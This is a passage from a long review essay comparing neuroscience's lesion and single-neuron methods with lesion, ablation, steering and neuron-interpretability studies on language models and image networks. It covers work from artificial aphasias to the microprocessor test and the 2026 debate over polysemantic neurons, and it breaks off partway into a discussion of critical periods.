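Clinicians divide aphasia into types. People with Broca's aphasia, which is classically linked to damage to the left frontal lobe, speak haltingly in short, ungrammatical phrases but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia, which usually follows damage to the temporal lobe, speak fluently but make little sense. In conduction aphasia the main difficulty is repeating what others say, and in anomic aphasia it is finding words.

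Neuropsychologists use cases of brain damage to work out how the brain divides up its tasks. If a stroke harms a person's grammar but spares word meaning, the two may depend on different parts of the brain. But grammar may just be more demanding, so that any damage would affect it first. A *double dissociation*, in which a second patient has impaired word meaning but intact grammar, rules this out because grammar can't be both harder and easier than word meaning.

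Double dissociations can arise without separate modules, though many researchers have taken them as evidence of such modules in the brain. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) gives an example from language models. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, which has a direction and a length, like an arrow. For disturbances of equal size, changing the direction harmed text prediction up to 42 times as much as changing the length did. Changing the length harmed subject–verb agreement more, lowering accuracy by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the direction. Direction and length are two properties of the same units, so this double dissociation isn't evidence of two separate places in the network.

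Researchers lesioned neural networks long before large language models existed. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network whose activity settles into stable patterns. The damaged network made errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person may replace a written word with one of similar meaning. Two years later, David Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage can produce crossed deficits in a network without separate modules, with one lesion impairing one ability more than another and a different lesion doing the reverse. These networks modeled particular human impairments, but Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied the same method to general-purpose language models.

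### Seven kinds of damage

Each transformer layer has two main parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier in the text. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. The *feed-forward* part then processes each position separately, using matrices called gate, up and down.

Roll and colleagues damaged one of these seven matrices in one layer at a time. They used five models of about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. A lesion of severity $s$ multiplies each weight in the matrix $W$ by a random 0 or 1:

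$$\widetilde W_{ij}=W_{ij}M_{ij},\qquad P(M_{ij}=0)=s$$

The severities were 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, plus 0% for the intact model. Each model answered 20 prompts, such as "Describe a happy childhood memory", "Do you cut grass with an axe?" and a request to repeat the word "catastrophe".

The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each output showed any of 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or missing function words. The symptoms come from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which adapts a clinical test to written text with the help of speech-language pathologists. Gemini also judged 6,000 human samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, with 1,000 from each of five aphasia groups and 1,000 from people without aphasia. Roll and colleagues scored symptoms instead of aphasia types because people with the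 same diagnosis can differ greatly.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. To compare the mixture of symptoms, the researchers calculated

$$\delta=\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_{21}^2}$$

where each $d$ is the difference between the two kinds of damage in how often one symptom occurred. The result was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. More than half of the sum under the root comes from a single symptom, unclear meaning, which was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward damage.

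The contrast between feed-forward and attention lesions is real but small, about as large as the effect of moving from one severity to the next. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into groups of three and four, the division into feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance, and the median for the others was 1.16 points. But a classifier that inferred the damaged part from a single lesion's symptoms was right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the lesion removed the whole matrix, the distance between feed-forward and attention grew to 8.05 points.

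Roll and colleagues write that feed-forward damage leads to vague or formulaic text, while attention damage affects fluency and word form. Their figures only partly support this, since false starts, which they count as a fluency symptom, were 0.98 points more common after feed-forward damage than after attention damage.

The details also depend on which language model does the scoring. In a sample of outputs, a second scorer, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of judgments, but most symptoms are absent from most texts, so two scorers would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.455, and a third scorer, Qwen, reached only 0.026. Gemma 4 also found a contrast between key damage and feed-forward damage, but the symptoms behind it tended to differ in the opposite direction from those Gemini found. Simple measurements that need no scorer,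 such as the share of unique words, also differed between the two kinds of damage. The two kinds therefore have different effects, but it is less certain what those effects are.

### Depth, tuning and size

Damage to early layers did the most harm, and lesions beyond about 70% of the way through a model had almost no effect. Three syntactic symptoms, including missing function words, peaked with lesions to the very first layers, and several semantic symptoms peaked with lesions in the first half. Symptoms of word form and fluency peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers work out meaning and grammar, and later layers put the result into words.

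The late peak is based on few cases. The researchers rescaled each symptom's rate by its own highest and lowest values, which hides how rare some symptoms were. On average, a fluency symptom appeared in 1.4% of the lesioned models' outputs and a word-form symptom in 0.2%.

Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions reduced the number of symptoms by 81% but hardly changed their relative frequencies, which had a correlation of 0.857 between tuned and untuned versions. The reduction may not be due only to greater resistance to damage. Roll and colleagues generated text by always choosing the most probable next token, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) notes that untuned models tend to repeat themselves under this method even when intact.

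In a model with 7 billion weights, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The contrast between gate and key damage returned when the researchers damaged several layers at once. At 25% severity, gate damage led to repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for key damage.

### Lesioned models compared with people

People and lesioned models showed many of the same symptoms, but at very different rates.

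| Symptom | Human samples | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of texts scored by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in the models. Of 306 human samples, 50 fitted a classical aphasia type, but none of the 255 from models did. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes depend on how a particular system learns and processes language, and are not an inevitable result of disrupting it.

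However, most of the models' symptoms did not come from the lesions. When the models wrote longer passages, the rate of semantic symptoms averaged 4.3% with lesions and 4.4% without them. For the group of symptoms that includes repetition loops and off-topic answers, the rates were 33.4% and 32.3%. The rates are similar partly because the averages include mild lesions and lesions in late layers, which had almost no effect. The table therefore mostly compares people with small models that tend to repeat themselves. In one test with gate damage, the loops disappeared when the researchers added some randomness to the choice of tokens and penalised repetition.

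### Zero is not a neutral value

During training, each part of a model adapts to the signals it normally receives from other parts. A lesion can produce signals that never occurred in training, so a bad output may reflect this unfamiliar input more than the loss of a particular function. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output. Researchers often substitute the component's average activity instead.

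In a related check on one model, Roll and colleagues replaced the damaged weights with the average weight of the matrix. The results were similar to those with zeros, but this is weak reassurance because positive and negative weights nearly cancel out, which made the replacement values only about 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced. When they used row or column averages, which were further from zero, the contrast between key and feed-forward damage matched the original much less closely (a similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.81). Using an average weight also doesn't restore a component's average activity.

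Another control gives clearer evidence that the location of the damage matters. Removing the key matrices from 13 layers shortened the average answer by about 90%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights barely changed its length. Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesion as a stress test rather than as direct evidence of what a component does in an intact model.

### When other parts compensate

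A lesion can also seem harmless because other parts of the model make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect in several model families after disabling single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. This *self-repair* was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, and it sometimes exceeded the original effect. Unlike a patient's recovery over months, it happens while the model processes a text, without further training.

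Some of this compensation happens without a backup taking over the lost work. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to the last normalisation step, which rescales the model's activity before the output. If a component stops contributing, the total activity may shrink, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. Other heads normally work against the word the model is about to choose. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that this opposition fell almost to zero when researchers disabled ten information-retrieving heads one after another. Weaker opposition supports the answer even if no other head supplies the missing information, though backup heads also contributed more.

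Compensation makes it risky to infer a component's importance from single lesions. A backup head may seem useless until the main head is disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore disables the main components first and then looks for others that have become important. The 7-billion-weight model that showed no symptoms after damage to one layer may have compensated in this way, or it may have depended less on any one layer, but Roll and colleagues didn't test which.

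### Scrambling experts

*Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports closer matches with human aphasia in a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of the model's 16 layers contains 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers expected the experts to specialise roughly as brain areas do. To lesion an expert, they replaced its weights with random numbers instead of zeros, reasoning that injured brain tissue often remains active.

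Wang and colleagues first damaged each expert alone and ranked the experts twice, by how much the model's scores fell on tests of meaning and on tests of grammar. They then damaged the top 10% of each ranking as a group, leaving out a few experts that were important for both. The meaning score fell from 0.57 to 0.11, and accuracy on grammar fell from 75.4% to 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. They compare the first result to Wernicke's aphasia and the second to Broca's.

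The comparison with patients relies on sample answers to one question, how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A patient with Broca's aphasia began "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." The model with damaged grammar experts mentioned a "classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". Both answers are repetitive, but malfunctioning language models often produce repetitive output.

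The experts were also less specialised than the comparison suggests. Damaging a single expert lowered the grammar score in 1,020 of 1,024 cases. Wang and colleagues do not establish a double dissociation, in which each group lesion harms one ability and largely spares the other, because they report each lesion's effect only on the ability it targeted.

They also studied recovery by keeping the damaged experts fixed and retraining the rest of the model on everyday conversations. Grammar accuracy rose to 65.4%, recovering about 44% of the loss, and the meaning score rose to 0.21, recovering about 25%. Retraining on examples from the tests themselves raised both scores above their original levels. The intact parts could evidently learn the tests, but this doesn't mean the model had regained its general language ability.

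### Learning from patients' transcripts

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, then compared this model with an ordinary one without experts. The researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They recorded which units contributed most to this learning and damaged up to 2% of those units in the original models.

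The effect of the damage was measured with a text version of the Aphasia Quotient, a clinical score from 0 to 100 that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. The intact models scored about 94 to 95, just above the 93.8 cut-off for aphasia. Damaging the selected units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random units.

This score measures the severity of an impairment, not its type, so a lower score doesn't show that a model has developed Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. In the ordinary model, the two lesions lowered the score by increasingly similar amounts as the damage grew. Their effects stayed further apart in the mixture-of-experts model, where the Wernicke lesion did more harm. The evidence for different types of aphasia is mainly a few sample answers, such as a bare "Yes" to "How are you today?" after the Broca lesion. Units that help a model learn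 to imitate patients may also matter for language in general. If so, damaging them would do more harm than random damage, whatever the type of aphasia.

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers blocked part of the response of a selected 1% of neurons in each layer. To control for general harm, they also disturbed the least similar neurons until text prediction suffered equally. In the model Mistral, this took about half of those neurons, yet only the small lesion caused a large drop on grammar tests. Matching the harm in this way shows a selective effect on grammar much more convincingly than a comparison with random lesions of the same size.

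A selective effect is harder to interpret when a study has fewer controls. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time on average. But many sentences can continue correctly with words from more than one category, so a change isn't necessarily an error.

### Matching individual stroke survivors

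In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared a model with individual patients instead of types of aphasia. They used results from 278 stroke survivors who had named the same 175 pictures. Each answer was correct or fell into one of six error categories: semantic errors ("corn" for "peas"), sound-alike errors ("pair" for "pear"), words similar in both sound and meaning, unrelated words, invented words and no answer.

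The model, LLaVA 1.6, accepts both pictures and text. Yang and colleagues disturbed a random selection of units in one of its 40 language layers by adding noise to their weights:

$$w\leftarrow w(1+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

They varied the layer, the share of units and the noise level $\sigma$, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. They regard noise as a more gradual kind of damage than setting weights to zero, but even the lowest noise level reverses the sign of about 18% of the selected weights, and the highest reverses about 31%. In a preliminary comparison on 81 patients, noise reproduced more complete profiles than zeroing did.

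For 97.8% of patients, at least one setting matched six or more of the seven categories, within the variation expected when a patient takes the test twice. For 79.5%, a setting matched all seven. The search was broad, however, covering 4,000 settings with 50 random selections of units for each. When Yang and colleagues kept each patient's best setting but took the median over the 50 selections, the match rate fell to 55.8%. Even five settings drawn at random matched about 35% of patients.

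The model's main failure was that it made too few sound-alike errors. These made up about 12% of the patients' answers, but at most 3.5% of the model's when averaged over layers. Yang and colleagues explain that the model can produce invented words that resemble the target but doesn't look up real words by their sound. Four of the six patients the model failed to match made mostly sound-alike errors.

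Damage to early layers harmed naming most, just as it harmed text most in Roll and colleagues' experiments. The model named 20.2% of the pictures correctly with damage to the first language layer and 71.9% with damage to the last. Yang and colleagues don't argue that the model and the patients fail for the same reason. They also didn't test whether a setting that matches a patient's naming errors predicts how that patient would do on another task.

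### What counts as a match

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. A category label discards the most information. A classifier whose only labels are "Broca's" and "Wernicke's" must assign one of them even to "the, the, the, the", an output from one of Roll and colleagues' lesioned models. An error profile, such as Yang and colleagues' seven counts, is more detailed but covers a single task. On a naming test, many kinds of breakdown count as no answer, which is also common among patients. A symptom mixture records repetition and wandering off topic separately, so it shows the failures most typical of machines.

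The studies also selected lesions differently. Yang and colleagues searched 200,000 damaged versions of a model for the best match to each patient, while Roll and colleagues averaged over all their lesions. The first study's finding that some damage can imitate a patient is therefore compatible with the second's finding that damage usually doesn't.

Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance when they looked for the best match. The symptom profile of anomic aphasia had a similarity of 0.81 with that of key damage, where 1 means the same relative pattern. Only this match remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But the profile of people without aphasia had a similarity of 0.70 with key damage, so the match isn't specific to aphasia.

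### Lesions that don't carry over

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* trained a classifier with a separate category for machine failure, called "model scrambles", and used it to search for sets of attention heads whose removal would make a model sound aphasic. The search silenced more and more heads until the classifier gave the intended label a probability above 0.5, then restored any heads that did not need to be silenced.

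The new method succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, which covered 11 models, two storytelling or instruction tasks and three targets: aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. On seven of the models, it reached its target in 38 of 42 attempts, while an older method, which zeroes weights and compares the output with patients' transcripts, did so in two. This comparison is biased towards the new method because the same classifier guided the search and judged the result, but human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels for the lesioned models.

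Broca and Wernicke lesions still damaged the model's language on new prompts, but they produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever story they tell. The lesions for the two types also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times as many as expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the search had not found separate modules for grammar and meaning.

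The researchers also tried *steering*, which changes a model's activity without damaging its weights. They had the model read transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, calculated the average difference in its activity between the two, and added that difference while it wrote. Steering generalised much better to new prompts. Excluding machine failures, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type of aphasia in 65% of Broca-steered answers and 63% of Wernicke-steered ones.

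The difference added during steering comes from patients' speech, so the model may be imitating a style it recognises. An intact model can write like someone with aphasia, just as an actor can speak that way without a brain injury. The steering result therefore doesn't show which parts of the model an injury would have to damage.

These experiments also show the value of checking automatic scores against human ones. Experts classed 77 of the steered answers as machine failures. The trained classifier gave 51 of them the same label, but a general-purpose language model used as a judge did so for only 23.

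Finally, the researchers tried to reverse the lesions by removing the matching aphasia direction from the model's activity. The answer lost its aphasic label in 53 of 54 cases, but in 52 of these it was then labelled a machine failure rather than normal speech. Removing a random direction had almost the same effect.

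## Neuroscience's methods tested on a microprocessor and on artificial neurons

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip, which engineers fully understand, and compared the results with its known design. They took the idea from Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Researchers who damage a language model can't check their conclusions this way, because nobody has a full account of how the model works.

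### Three games on a simulated chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an early Atari game console. Another team had photographed the exposed silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches, connect. A simulation based on this wiring diagram was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three kinds of behaviour. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, without a player.

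Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and moves on to the next. An instruction might add two numbers held in *registers*, small stores inside the chip. The chip adds them with an adder, a circuit of logic gates that are each made from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would lead to a description like this.

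In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The other lesions had no effect. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that isn't specific to any game, so the results don't show that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". The games probably differ in which operations they need while starting up, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games. Some of the harm may also come from false signals sent by the stuck transistor, as with zeroed weights in a language model.

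They also measured *tuning*, which is how a neuron's firing rate depends on some property of the stimulus. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because brightness and transistor activity both vary between stages of a game.

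Several other results resembled brain recordings. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but larger groups switched together in ways that independent transistors would not. Average activity in different regions of the chip had its own rhythms. Researchers might take such rhythms in a brain as a clue to how regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation.

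*Granger causality* tests whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past together than from its own past alone. Jonas and Kording applied it to the average activity of five regions of the microprocessor. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

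The only analysis that used all 3,510 transistors at once compressed their activity into six signals that changed over time. Two of these followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of how the chip works. However, Jonas and Kording recognized them by comparing the six signals with 25 known ones, and they chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable result.

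Even the complete wiring diagram didn't explain the chip. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into several "types" by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups were informative because they reflected the transistors' roles in the circuit, such as whether they stored information, but they fell far short of explaining what the circuit computes.

Jonas and Kording conclude that more data would not be enough, since they had complete data and still fell well short of the textbook description of the chip. They set no numerical standard for success, and some of their methods did find true facts, so how badly the methods failed is partly a matter of judgement. They explain that lesions could have revealed more about the circuit responsible for a calculation if the chip had repeated only that calculation, but even starting up a game involves many operations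 at once. They also say that researchers who already knew that chips contain adders could have looked for one.

The study has also influenced other fields. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell biology, compares it to research on gene regulation, where biologists have learned a lot but often still lack a satisfying explanation of the mechanism.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a chip in important ways. A brain is slower, works far more in parallel, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. They advise caution in generalising from one to the other, but argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter can change anything in it.

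However, a simpler system isn't necessarily easier for these methods to analyze. For 44% of the transistors, disabling just that one stopped every game, whereas most animals can lose a single neuron without obvious harm. A method that averages over many similar, partly redundant cells could work in a brain but fail on a chip where almost every part has a precise job.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Grace Lindsay proposes trained networks as a better test. Their units, like neurons, combine many weighted inputs and work in parallel, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict some of the activity in a primate's visual cortex. Lindsay requires only that the network meet the method's assumptions. It doesn't have to work the way a brain does, just as researchers can apply the same method to two species that solve a task differently.

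Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task, which seems to defeat the purpose of testing on a system with a known answer. Lindsay regards this as an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may read it into their results. They can instead check an explanation by using it to predict the outcome of a new experiment. Lindsay grades the results of a method on four levels:

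1. The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
2. They suggest an idea, but not one clear enough to test.
3. They suggest a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the idea.

For example, suppose a network classifies handwritten digits with different kinds of visual noise added. A method called demixed PCA is designed to separate the network's activity into patterns linked to the digit and patterns linked to the noise. If it succeeds, it has reached the third level, because the experimenter can now remove the noise patterns. If removing them improves the network's classification of digits, the method has reached the fourth level.

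A confirmed prediction may not be enough to show that an explanation is right. Someone who believed the chip had "Donkey Kong transistors" could predict that damaging one would stop Donkey Kong but not Pitfall, and repeated tests would confirm the prediction. They would discover the mistake only by testing a new game. Predictions therefore need to cover conditions other than those that suggested the explanation.

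Lindsay expects some methods to be difficult to test on ordinary artificial networks, because they depend on rhythms or local electric fields, which these networks don't have. Several of the methods used on the chip are of this kind. A network may also have no simple description. Lindsay thinks neuroscientists should take that outcome seriously, because the same could be true of the brain. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every result, so that failures are reported as well as successes.

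*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain areas whose activity appeared to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false positives. According to Méloux and colleagues, many methods for explaining networks, including some that use causal experiments, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network could therefore serve as a control. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

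### How selectivity is measured

Lindsay's main example of a method already tested on artificial networks is measuring single-cell selectivity. Neuroscientists have long recorded from one cell at a time to find out what it responds to, which is how Hubel and Wiesel made their discoveries in the visual cortex. It is natural to assume that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of input is important for processing it.

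In an image classifier, researchers can measure how strongly a unit prefers one class of pictures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used this index:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity over all other classes. A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero when the unit is silent. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

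Suppose a unit's average activity is 6 for dogs, 3 for cats, 2 for cars and 1 for ships. The last three average 2, so the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A second unit averages 6 for both dogs and cats and 0 for cars and ships. It also scores 0.5, although it separates animals from vehicles perfectly. A low or middling score therefore doesn't mean that a unit carries little information. The index also covers only the classes the network must name, and a unit may be highly selective for curves but not for any of those classes.

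Morcos and colleagues (2018) silenced units in trained networks and found that selective units were no more important to performance than others. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary of that work, networks with more selective units did no better on new pictures, and sometimes did worse.

Later lesion studies gave mixed results. Amjad and colleagues got the same result when they silenced single units, but selectivity appeared to be beneficial when they silenced increasing numbers of units together. Zhou and colleagues found that silencing a selective unit lowered accuracy on certain classes, though not always the class it was most selective for, and that gains on other classes could leave overall accuracy unchanged. Ukita found that silencing the units most selective for edge orientation did more harm than silencing the least selective ones. Studies of language networks also gave mixed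 results.

Redundancy could explain some of the disagreement, since other units may take over the function of a silenced one, as backup heads do in language models. A lesion also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units, because it removes a unit after the network has learned to rely on it.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

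$$L=L_{\text{classification}}-\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

$\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units, excluding the output layer, which has to be selective to classify inputs. A negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down during training, and a positive one pushes it up. They trained each network 20 times at each setting, with different random seeds.

| Network and pictures | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
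|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | down about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested and dropped to about 25% at the largest.

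The penalty could have spread selectivity across combinations of units without reducing it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network.

The experiment shows that these networks can classify pictures well with little class selectivity in their individual units. But a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently from an ordinary one, so the experiment doesn't rule out that ordinary networks use their selective units. The results also concern only image classifiers and only selectivity for classes, so they are compatible with Ukita's finding that selectivity for edges is useful.

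### Untested intuitions

Leavitt and Morcos took their index from earlier work on networks, which had borrowed it from neuroscience. Newer experiments in neuroscience had also raised doubts about how much single-cell selectivity matters. Their second paper of that year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argues more broadly that researchers rely too much on untested intuitions, whatever their source, and that striking pictures make this worse. A picture of what excites a unit encourages people to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit has a clearly defined job, and that it is typical of the network.

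The first assumption can fail even for a very simple unit. Suppose a unit detects random static, and an experimenter searches for the image that produces its strongest response. If the static's pixel values follow a bell curve around grey, the search may end with a plain grey square, because grey is the most probable value for each pixel and an all-grey image is therefore the most probable single image. But a small colour picture has 3,072 values, and a typical sample of static lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 standard deviations from plain grey, so the unit's "ideal" image looks nothing like the static it detects.

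Their other main example is *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues found that when they replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, several methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use a network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked convincing. In another study, showing people such maps did not help them predict a network's answers.

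Leavitt and Morcos see a place for intuition, but they want researchers to turn an intuition into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and to decide beforehand what result would count against it.

### The return to single neurons in 2026

Language models raised a different objection to studying single neurons, because neurons in the feed-forward layers often seemed to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the neurons' activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

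Several groups have recently challenged this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons is as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. He includes his own work in this criticism, since he helped find the best-known example, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons.

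From early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the definition of a "job" matters too. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so the number of jobs it has depends on how much of the weak activity a researcher includes. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise.

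Cammarata also suggests why some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history shows how each response grew out of the last, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. More impressively, text written from the descriptions could excite neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This comes close to Lindsay's highest level, because the descriptions led to a new experiment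 that worked. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on inputs that look unrelated, some about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

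Shone and Dunlap also used single neurons of this kind to detect harmful text and to steer models. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Part of the case is that a model needs few of its neurons at any moment. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's expert layers for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons is complicated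 even if each neuron is easy to describe. The study did not test the 90% estimate. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it's also unknown whether the findings apply to leading companies' models, whose designs are unpublished.

### Interpretable neurons and important neurons

The 2026 findings don't overturn those of Leavitt and Morcos, because the two lines of work address different questions. Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap argue that people can work out what most neurons do. Morcos and colleagues tested whether neurons that prefer one class matter more to performance than other neurons. A neuron with an obvious function can be dispensable if others perform the same function, while a neuron that responds to many classes can be essential.

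The "John" neuron would score low on a topic-based selectivity index because it fires for both computer security and the Bible, yet its job is easy to state. The sparsity result also doesn't establish which neurons matter most, because it compares strong activity with weak activity, and both selective and unselective neurons can fire strongly.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This fits the earlier evidence that lesions to single units can be misleading. A closer counterpart to Leavitt and Morcos's experiment would be to train a language model with a penalty on neurons that serve only one function, and measure how much worse it predicts text.

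## Whether a shared effect explains how a network works

Achille and colleagues infer from their experiments on blur that critical periods "may arise from information processing, rather than biochemical, phenomena". In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that critical periods arise from fundamental constraints on learning in both biological and artificial systems. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

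### The argument in steps

The reasoning has six steps:

1. In animals, a temporary deficit does lasting harm early in life and little harm later.
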